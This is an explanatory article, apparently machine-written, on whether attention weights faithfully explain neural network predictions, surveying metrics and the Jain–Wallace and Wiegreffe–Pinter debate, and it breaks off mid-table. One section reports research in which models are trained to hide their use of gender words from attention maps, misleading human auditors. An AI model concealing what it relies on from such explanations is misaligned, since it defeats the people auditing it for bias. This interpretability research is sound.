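# Faithfulness of attention-based explanations and which parts of an attention module matter for it

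## What an attention module computes and what a faithful explanation is

Attention lets a neural network combine information from many positions of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, into a weighted sum. The network computes new weights for every input. The weights are usually positive and add up to one, so they are easy to draw as a heatmap, or attention map, over the words or image regions. Researchers have often presented these maps as explanations of a network's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed that practice for text classifiers and other language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the large debate that followed. Some of the disagreement is about experiments, but much of it is about what an attention weight multiplies and what people want from an explanation.

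### From scores to a prediction

Attention weights were first used in neural networks for machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead kept one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, it computed a new weighted sum of those vectors, called the context vector.

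An encoder, meaning the layers below the attention module, first turns each input position $j$ into a representation. The module then compares a key vector $k_j$ for each position with a query vector $q$, which stands for whatever the network is computing at that moment (the next word of a translation, say, or the answer to a question). The comparison yields a score $s_j$. A normalisation function, usually softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$. Each weight multiplies the value vector $v_j$ of its position, and the sum of these products is the context vector $c$. In the version of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, the steps are

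$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

or, for many queries at once, $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. If their components and those of the query are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors produce widely spread scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, and they divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to prevent it. Bahdanau and colleagues scored each pair of vectors with a small neural network instead ("additive" attention).

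In a simple classifier, an output layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the context vector $c$ into a prediction, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$, where $\sigma$ produces probabilities. Jain and Wallace studied classifiers of this form that use the encoder's representation of a word as both its key and its value.

Take an input of three tokens (words or pieces of words) with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so softmax gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An attention map of this input would colour the first token most strongly. Now suppose that the classifier is linear and has no output function. Its output is then $\theta \cdot c = \sum_j \alpha_j (\theta \cdot v_j)$, which means that each value vector enters the result only through the single number $\theta \cdot v_j$. Let those numbers be −1, +4 and +1. The output is

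$$0.665 \times (-1) + 0.245 \times 4 + 0.090 \times 1 \approx 0.40$$

The example makes a simplification that matters a great deal in practice by treating each value vector as if it belonged to one token. Most encoders mix information across tokens before the attention module receives it. Bahdanau and colleagues used a recurrent encoder that reads the sentence in both directions, and they note that each resulting vector contains information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on one word and its neighbours. A large weight on position 5 therefore applies to a vector that is centred on word 5 but also contains information about other words. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also built classifiers whose encoder processes each word separately, so each weight does correspond to one word.

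### Heads, layers and residual connections

A transformer complicates the picture in three ways. It runs several attention computations, or heads, side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of length 64, joined their outputs end to end and passed the result through one more linear map. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the same operation as a sum over input positions $j$ and heads $h$:

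$$\text{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

where $f^{(h)}$ is the linear transformation that head $h$ applies to an input vector. Every position thus has as many weights as there are heads, and each weight multiplies a different vector. People who want a single map commonly average the weights over heads, but the network itself never computes or uses that average.

Transformers also stack attention layers, six of them in the original encoder. From the second layer upwards, the value vectors are built from the outputs of earlier attention, so even a transformer that starts from separate word vectors soon loses the correspondence between position and word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this loss in a six-layer, eight-head transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or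 plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They compared the attention weights at the position that feeds the classifier with the effect of blanking out each word. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and it recovered only to 0.29 in the last. The correlations varied widely between sentences (standard deviations from 0.27 to 0.52) and come from one small network on one task, but the drop after the first layer is clear. Tracing a word up through the layers by weights alone requires multiplying the weights along each path from the word to the position of interest, then adding up the results.

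Even that sum would miss the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A transformer's attention block computes $\text{LN}(\text{ATTN}(x_i) + x_i)$, where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector. The block adds $x_i$, the representation at position $i$, whatever the attention weights are. Abnar and Zuidema allowed for this by averaging the matrix of attention weights with an identity matrix, which gives attention and the residual connection equal shares. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls the equal split an unjustified assumption, and measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues support this criticism. They decomposed the block's output exactly into one vector per input token and compared the lengths of these vectors to find what share came from tokens other than the one at position $i$.

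In the language model BERT-base, the attention weights alone would put that share at 97% on average, and the equal split would put it at about 49%. When Kobayashi and colleagues included the actual value vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation, it fell to 18.8%, and to 16.2% in the related model RoBERTa-base. The share ranged from about 1% to 61% across tokens and layers in BERT-base, and shallower models mixed more (37% in BERT-tiny). Vector length is only a proxy for influence, since later layers may depend heavily on a short vector. The figures also leave out the feed-forward network that follows each attention block. Still, a map of one layer's weights shows a process that supplies, on average, under a fifth of that block's output. Some newer designs also add a gate (a learned multiplier that can shrink the module's output towards zero) or registers (extra tokens that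 hold information).

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the three-token classifier, the process is the arithmetic given above, and a faithful explanation would let a reader correctly infer each token's role in it.

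An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what people find reasonable, but nothing ties its text to the model's computation. They also construct a fictional heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could recognize errors from the odd-looking maps, but every map would misrepresent how the model works. Unfaithful explanations can do more harm when someone acts on their content, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons for it.

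In the opposite case, a model relies on something that people would not. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of an image classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A map that highlights the grass is correct about this classifier, but it will score poorly when compared with the outline of the cow.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. If raters already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators marked as the right evidence also measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model,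 task or region of the input space. Their proposal does not specify how to measure the degree of faithfulness, which much of the later dispute is about.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) further divides faithfulness into two requirements. The size of an explanation's scores should match the importance of the inputs, and the sign should match the direction of their effect on the prediction. The paper counts a violation when the input with the strongest score pushes the prediction in the opposite direction to the one its sign indicates.

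### Two meanings of "ablation"

Studies of attention use the word "ablation" for two procedures. One is an input-removal test, which checks an explanation of one particular network. Abnar and Zuidema use such a test in their blank-out method, which they call an input ablation. They replace one word at a time with a placeholder, leave the trained network unchanged, and record how much the probability of the correct class changes.

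A component ablation changes the network to find out what a part of it contributes. In *T-TAME*, for example, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) train a separate attention mechanism to produce explanation maps for a pretrained image classifier (the backbone), whose parameters they keep fixed. In their ablation study, they vary the design of the method, including which backbone layers supply its input, and compare the quality of the resulting maps.

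The two procedures differ in whether the experimenter removes part of the data or part of the architecture. They are easy to confuse because the second usually depends on the first. To find out whether a component makes explanations more faithful, an experimenter removes it, often retrains the model, and then scores the new explanations, commonly with an input-removal test. Retraining doesn't cleanly distinguish the two procedures, because one input-removal test, ROAR, also retrains the model after each removal of inputs.

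### The standard measures

Most of these measures assume that removing an input that an explanation ranks highly should affect the model's output. Below, $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full input $x$.

**Rank correlation with leave-one-out scores.** Jain and Wallace delete each word $t$ in turn and compute the change in the whole output distribution,

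$$\Delta_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| f_y(x) - f_y(x_{-t}) \right|$$

where $y$ runs over the classes and $x_{-t}$ is the input without word $t$. They compare the ranking of words by $\Delta_t$ with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's $\tau$. This statistic takes every pair of words, subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 reversed rankings. The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of each word's effect. Abnar and Zuidema use Spearman's coefficient, another rank correlation on the same scale.

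**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, remove a group of words together. If $r$ is the set of words that the explanation ranks highest,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 when the highlighted words are removed and to 0.85 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, where higher is better. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, where lower is better despite the name. Both scores depend on how many words $r$ contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

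The benchmark also includes evidence marked by human annotators, so plausibility and faithfulness can be compared numerically. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the annotators better than LIME's scores did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored higher on averaged comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Attention scored below both LIME and simple gradients on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets.

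**Deletion and insertion curves.** Petsiuk and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. They remove pixels step by step, from the most to the least important according to the map, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. If $x_{-q}$ is the image without its top fraction $q$ of pixels, and $x_{+q}$ an image that contains only that fraction,

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-q})\, dq, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+q})\, dq$$

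A good map gives a small area under the deletion curve, because the probability falls sharply early on, and a large area under the insertion curve. These areas are closely related to the averaged ERASER scores. Averaged comprehensiveness, for instance, is $f(x)$ minus the mean height of a deletion curve at five points.

The result depends on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, but they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image because a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. The same problem arises with text, where Liu and colleagues average over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

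**Average Drop and Increase in Confidence.** *Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduced this pair for image classifiers. Each test image $i$ is multiplied by its explanation map, so that only the highlighted regions stay bright. With $Y_i$ for the model's confidence in its class on the full image and $O_i$ for its confidence on the masked one, over $N$ images,

$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{IC} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

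A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%, and a lower Average Drop is better. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images on which the model becomes more confident when the background is removed, and higher is better. Neither metric is reliable alone. For example, a map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect Average Drop of 0% but the worst possible Increase in Confidence, also 0%. Ntrougkas and colleagues therefore report both metrics. They also repeat the test with only the top-ranked pixels of each map, down to 15% of the image, so that a method cannot score well just by highlighting a large area.

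## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Before 2019, many researchers assumed that a word with a high attention weight had helped to cause the output. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Researchers also relied on this assumption when auditing models for bias. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that one study of occupation classifiers used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check the models for gender bias.

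Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption that attention weights explain predictions, so they worked out what should follow if it were true. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

### Disagreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, news stories, newsgroup posts, hospital records and tweets about drug side effects, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores and with gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed.

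| Task and predicted class | Mean Kendall's τ with gradients | Mean Kendall's τ with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.08 means they agree on 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the correlations on long texts were statistically significant, but Jain and Wallace attribute this to the number of words, which makes even a weak relationship detectable.

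One objection is that a long review contains many words that hardly matter, and noise in their ranking lowers Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace accept this but reply that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, the agreement between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either, except on SNLI, the sentence-pair task. Correlations were also much higher in models whose encoder does not mix information across words.

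Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the problem by considering only the most influential word. Their model, also built on an LSTM, identifies the sentiment that one person or thing in a sentence holds towards another. They masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention weight, before reaching it. On one of their tasks, attention learned in the ordinary way did not concentrate on the words the model relied on.

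Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth, and that how highly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Low agreement with both is a reason to doubt attention as an explanation, but intervening on the weights would be a stronger test.

### Removing the highest-weighted inputs

Serrano and Smith ran such a test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors that the attention module receives by importance, whatever mixture of words those vectors contain. This is an easier standard than identifying important words. They set chosen weights to zero in a trained classifier, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classification layer again. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied their final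 attention layer to sentences, others to all the words of a document.

The first results were fairly favourable to attention. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But the two effects often differed only slightly, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class for only 9% of Yahoo questions, 10% of Amazon and Yelp reviews and 14% of IMDB reviews. The documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, so that sentence was a sizeable part of each. Redundancy probably explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

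Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. They repeated this with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. If another order changes the decision after fewer removals, ranking by attention does not give the smallest set of items on which the decision depends.

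The three-token classifier from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its tokens contributed −1, +4 and +1 per unit of weight. Suppose it answers "yes" when the output is above zero. The original output was 0.40, so the answer is "yes". Removing the first token, which has the highest weight, raises the output to 3.19. Removing the second as well leaves only the third token and an output of 1, so the answer is still "yes". The gradients with respect to the three weights are −1, +4 and +1, so ranking the tokens by gradient puts the second token first. Removing that token alone lowers the output to −0.76 and changes the answer.

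Serrano and Smith tested 16 trained models with encoders. In ten of them, removing words in gradient order changed the decision after fewer removals than attention order did for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention order did. Attention order usually needed fewer removals than random order, so attention carries some information about importance. In the word-level models with recurrent encoders, however, the decision often didn't change until a large fraction of several hundred words had been removed, including many with minute weights. A heatmap that colours five or six words would explain such a decision poorly. The experiments cover only text classification and the final attention layer, and they define importance by the predicted class alone.

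Evidence from larger language models supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by four measures in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. Raw attention weights gave a worse ranking than the other three measures, all of which take the value vectors into account. Cunningham and Cirone left out attention sinks, the positions that receive much attention but carry little information, because zeroing their value vectors would have made attention look even worse. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also reports that earlier attention-based methods for tracing generated text to its sources were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others.

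### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their second expectation by changing the attention weights while keeping the encoder's output fixed. First they shuffled each input's weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. For many inputs this change was close to zero, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69, its maximum, for distributions that put their weight on entirely different words. For many inputs in every kind of task, the divergence came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original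 map highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 with both. They argue that the two words cannot both be primarily responsible, so a reader who sees only the first map and attributes the score to "waste" has been misled.

Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a great deal and the search found only alternatives close to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves away from them. Records without the diagnosis contain no such words, and for those the search again found very different weights.

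Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried a milder intervention on small language models. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which increased the weights on those tokens by 16–24%. This did not significantly improve the use of earlier text in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B it helped at short distances and hurt at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. It seemed to harm LLaMA-3.2-3B, though that result comes from only two runs. The study is weaker evidence than the shuffling experiment because the average weight per position rose only from about 0.011 to 0.014 at most, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away. The changes in the last two models also suggest that attention does affect behaviour, though not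 in the way one would expect from the weights alone.

### Why alternative weights exist

The search succeeded for a reason that lies in the arithmetic of attention. Let $\delta_j$ be a change to the weight of position $j$. The new weights $\alpha_j + \delta_j$ produce the same context vector as the old ones, and still sum to one, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

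because then $\sum_j (\alpha_j + \delta_j) v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = c$. Later layers receive only $c$ from the attention module, so nothing after it can differ. The new weights must also satisfy $\alpha_j + \delta_j \geq 0$, since softmax never produces a negative weight.

If the input is long enough, an attention head's weights can change without affecting its output. For an input of $n$ positions, there are $n$ unknowns, one for the change in each weight. The changes must sum to zero, which gives one equation, and must leave the output the same, which gives $d_v$ equations, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. If $n > d_v + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so non-zero solutions must exist, and they fill a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. Softmax gives every position a weight above zero, so a small enough multiple of any solution leaves all the weights positive.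 Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this for transformer attention heads in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. BERT-base has heads of size 64, so such changes are guaranteed to exist from 66 tokens. The space of solutions has at least 63 dimensions at 128 tokens and at least 447 at 512 tokens.

The proof shows that alternative weights exist, but not how different they can be from the original ones. A change to the weights can grow only until one of them reaches zero. If one token has almost all the attention, the other weights are already close to zero, so many of the possible changes are too small to see on an attention map. Brunner and colleagues note that if a single token had a weight of exactly 1, there might be no alternative.

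For inputs of up to $d_v + 1$ positions, the counting argument does not guarantee that different attention weights can produce the same context vector. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and found that the value vectors of up to 64 tokens were linearly independent, meaning that none was a weighted sum of the others. In that case, every change of weights alters the context vector, so there are only approximate alternatives. Some changes nearly cancel out and move the context vector so little that the later layers' outputs barely change.

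A prediction can stay the same even when the context vector changes. Jain and Wallace's binary classifiers reduce the context vector to the single number $\theta \cdot c$, so a change in the attention weights has to satisfy only two equations to preserve the prediction. The weight changes must sum to zero, and so must their effects on the output. Three words are enough to make this possible. In the three-token example, the weight changes are −0.36, −0.24 and +0.60, and their effects on the output are +0.36, −0.96 and +0.60. The new weights are 0.305, 0.005 and 0.690. The output is still 0.40, but the third token now has the largest weight, and the second, which supplied most of the support for the answer, has almost none.

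The search's tolerance also admits more alternatives when a model is confident. For a review with a score of 0.01, every score from 0 to 0.02 counts as the same prediction, which covers all values of $\theta \cdot c$ below about −3.9. So it is not surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternatives even for film-review sentences, which average 19 words.

This proves that a prediction does not determine the weights behind it. It also rules out the common reading of a heatmap as showing that the model would have decided differently if it had attended to other words. It does not prove that the learned weights had no role. A total of 5 can come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, but a calculator that added 2 and 3 did use those numbers. Likewise, the network used $\alpha_j$, not $\alpha_j + \delta_j$. Whether $\alpha_j$ shows the importance of position $j$ depends on the value vectors, and non-uniqueness gives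 no information about them. Jain and Wallace also concede that several explanations may be valid at once, as when a review contains more than one damning remark.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to reduce all sets of weights that give the same output to a single set by removing the part of the weights that cancels. They say that this set is always a probability distribution, but it can contain negative weights. If the weights in the three-token example were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their procedure would give the second token a weight of −0.14.

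A network may also be unable to produce the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose theirs freely and acknowledge that the attention module might be unlikely to generate them. Bhardwaj and colleagues make a related criticism of the proof by Brunner and colleagues. The rank of a head's score matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the length of a key vector, which is 64 in the model Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. They constructed 1,000 random alternatives for each of a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and every one required a higher rank than the head could supply. The head might still be able to produce alternatives that the random sampling missed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard the weights of ordinary transformers as prone to non-uniqueness.

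### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues object to freely chosen weights on similar grounds: nobody would rely on weights that the model never produced. They therefore trained models whose own weights are misleading. (Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter did something similar in their reply to Jain and Wallace.) They selected words that a model needs for its task, such as "Ms." and "he", and added a penalty to the training loss:

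$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the selected words receive no attention and grows without limit as their combined share of the attention approaches 1.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a BiLSTM model to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data they had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. The model reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. It normally put 50.3% of its attention on those words. When training penalized that attention, the share fell to 0.08% and accuracy remained at 96.4%. In a second task, identifying the gender of a biography's subject with labels based on the pronouns, the share fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent while accuracy stayed at 100%.

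BERT's attention was equally easy to manipulate. Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised attention to the review. Even in the head that attended to the review most, the review's share of attention fell from 96.2% to under 0.01%, while accuracy hardly changed (90.8% before, 90.7% after). The BiLSTM's accuracy, however, fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, and a simpler model without an encoder also lost accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that both had too few parameters to classify the reviews accurately while keeping attention away from them.

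The models still used the pronouns, despite their small attention weights, in at least two ways. The BiLSTM copied information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention module received it. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training, this model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. The model without an encoder could not copy information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned very large vectors for the pronouns, which still had a substantial effect when multiplied by very small weights.

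These experiments show that a model can be highly accurate and have a reasonable-looking map that is still misleading. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training, which includes no such penalty. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies with the original highlighting and 50 with the manipulated highlighting, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the original maps and none of the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They also rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). The study had only three participants, but they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

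## The case that the answer depends on the task and the test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months, in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They were convinced by the evidence that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They objected to the other half of the argument, in which Jain and Wallace gave a trained classifier very different attention weights and obtained the same predictions.

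Training adjusts the attention module, the encoder and the output layer together, so each part comes to depend on the others. Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and chose new weights separately for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this shows only that such weights are possible in theory, since no trained model had produced them. According to Bibal and colleagues, Yiming Ju and colleagues later denied that a network with manipulated weights counts as a trained model at all.

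Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be unique. Other weights may lead to the same prediction, but the network computed one particular set, so attention can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses this argument to justify showing attention over the sentences of a legal case, and also checks whether predictions change without the highest-weighted sentences. Jain and Wallace respond that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. They have a point, because readers of a heatmap will usually assume that the uncoloured words did not matter.

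### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace. They began by training models that give every position the same weight, making the context vector a plain average. With uniform weights, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, from 0.938 to 0.899 for distinguishing two types of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for full film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on film-review sentences (SST) and two news and newsgroup datasets.

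This test comes first because it determines whether the others are worth running. If a model does as well with uniform weights, its learned weights cannot explain much on that task, and shuffling them can be expected to change little. In the three-token classifier from the earlier sections, uniform weights give an output of (−1 + 4 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.33, so the answer is still "yes" from the value vectors alone. On the basis of this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

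A model with uniform attention weights can still treat words differently. Its encoder can learn to do the selecting that attention would otherwise do, by giving uninformative words value vectors that barely affect the output.

### Random seeds, a diagnostic model and a trained imitator

Two networks trained on the same data will have somewhat different attention weights if they start from different random values. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation with eight random seeds per dataset. The weights were similar across seeds on SST but varied widely on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis. The wide variation makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those same records.

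The next test asked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple diagnostic model that processes each word separately and multiplies the result by a weight fixed in advance. They compared several sources for those weights:

| Weights in the diagnostic model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
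| Learned by the diagnostic model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an imitator trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the margin on SST is tiny. Because the simple model processes each word without access to its neighbours, the BiLSTM's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show which words the BiLSTM relied on. The weights may also carry some information from the context, since the BiLSTM processes the whole text before computing them.

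The imitator in the last row comes from the fourth test, which repairs the flaw that Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in the original search. They trained a complete new model $a$ to reproduce the predictions of a base model $b$ while attending to different positions, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the two models' predictions differ, using the same formula as the leave-one-out scores. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to reward attention weights that differ from the base model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. One set of parameters must now produce the misleading weights for every input.

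The imitators had considerable success. On IMDB, one reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights (out of a possible 0.69) and kept an F1 score of 0.905. Diabetes was harder. An imitator with a divergence of 0.409 matched the base model's score of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say the earlier search greatly exaggerated the effect, because it found weights equally far from the originals while changing the predictions much less. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained imitator still spread it over several.

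Wiegreffe and Pinter also treat the imitators' poor performance in the diagnostic model as evidence against them. On IMDB, the imitator's weights scored 0.700, well below the 0.863 from uniform weights. They conclude that attention learns something about the words in ordinary training that is lost in an imitator. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it looks, because an imitator can copy information from one position to another before attention is applied, like the BiLSTM that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of pronouns. Its weights would then be useless to a model that reads words one at a time, even if they accurately showed which vectors the imitator used. On diabetes, the imitator that supplied the weights was also a poorer classifier itself.

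### Single texts, pairs of texts and translation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, extended the uniform-weight test to more tasks and offered a reason why the results differ. In a classifier that reads a single text, the query is usually one vector $q$ that the network learned in training and uses for every input. The score of position $j$ is $q \cdot \tanh(W h_j + b)$, where $h_j$ is the encoder's output at that position and $W$ and $b$ are also fixed after training. Vashishth and colleagues point out that this has nearly the form of a gated unit,

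$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

in which $f$ leaves the input unchanged, $g$ computes the scores, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Softmax takes the place of $\sigma$, which would normally squash each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. Attention of this kind turns each vector up or down according to its own content. When the network compares two texts or writes a translation, the query depends on the other text or on the words written so far, and the reduction to a gate fails.

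Vashishth and colleagues infer that the attention weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The algebra alone does not establish this, because a gate that blocks one word and passes another still affects the output, and its settings are part of what the network computed. Their experiments are better evidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where it gives BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

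| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
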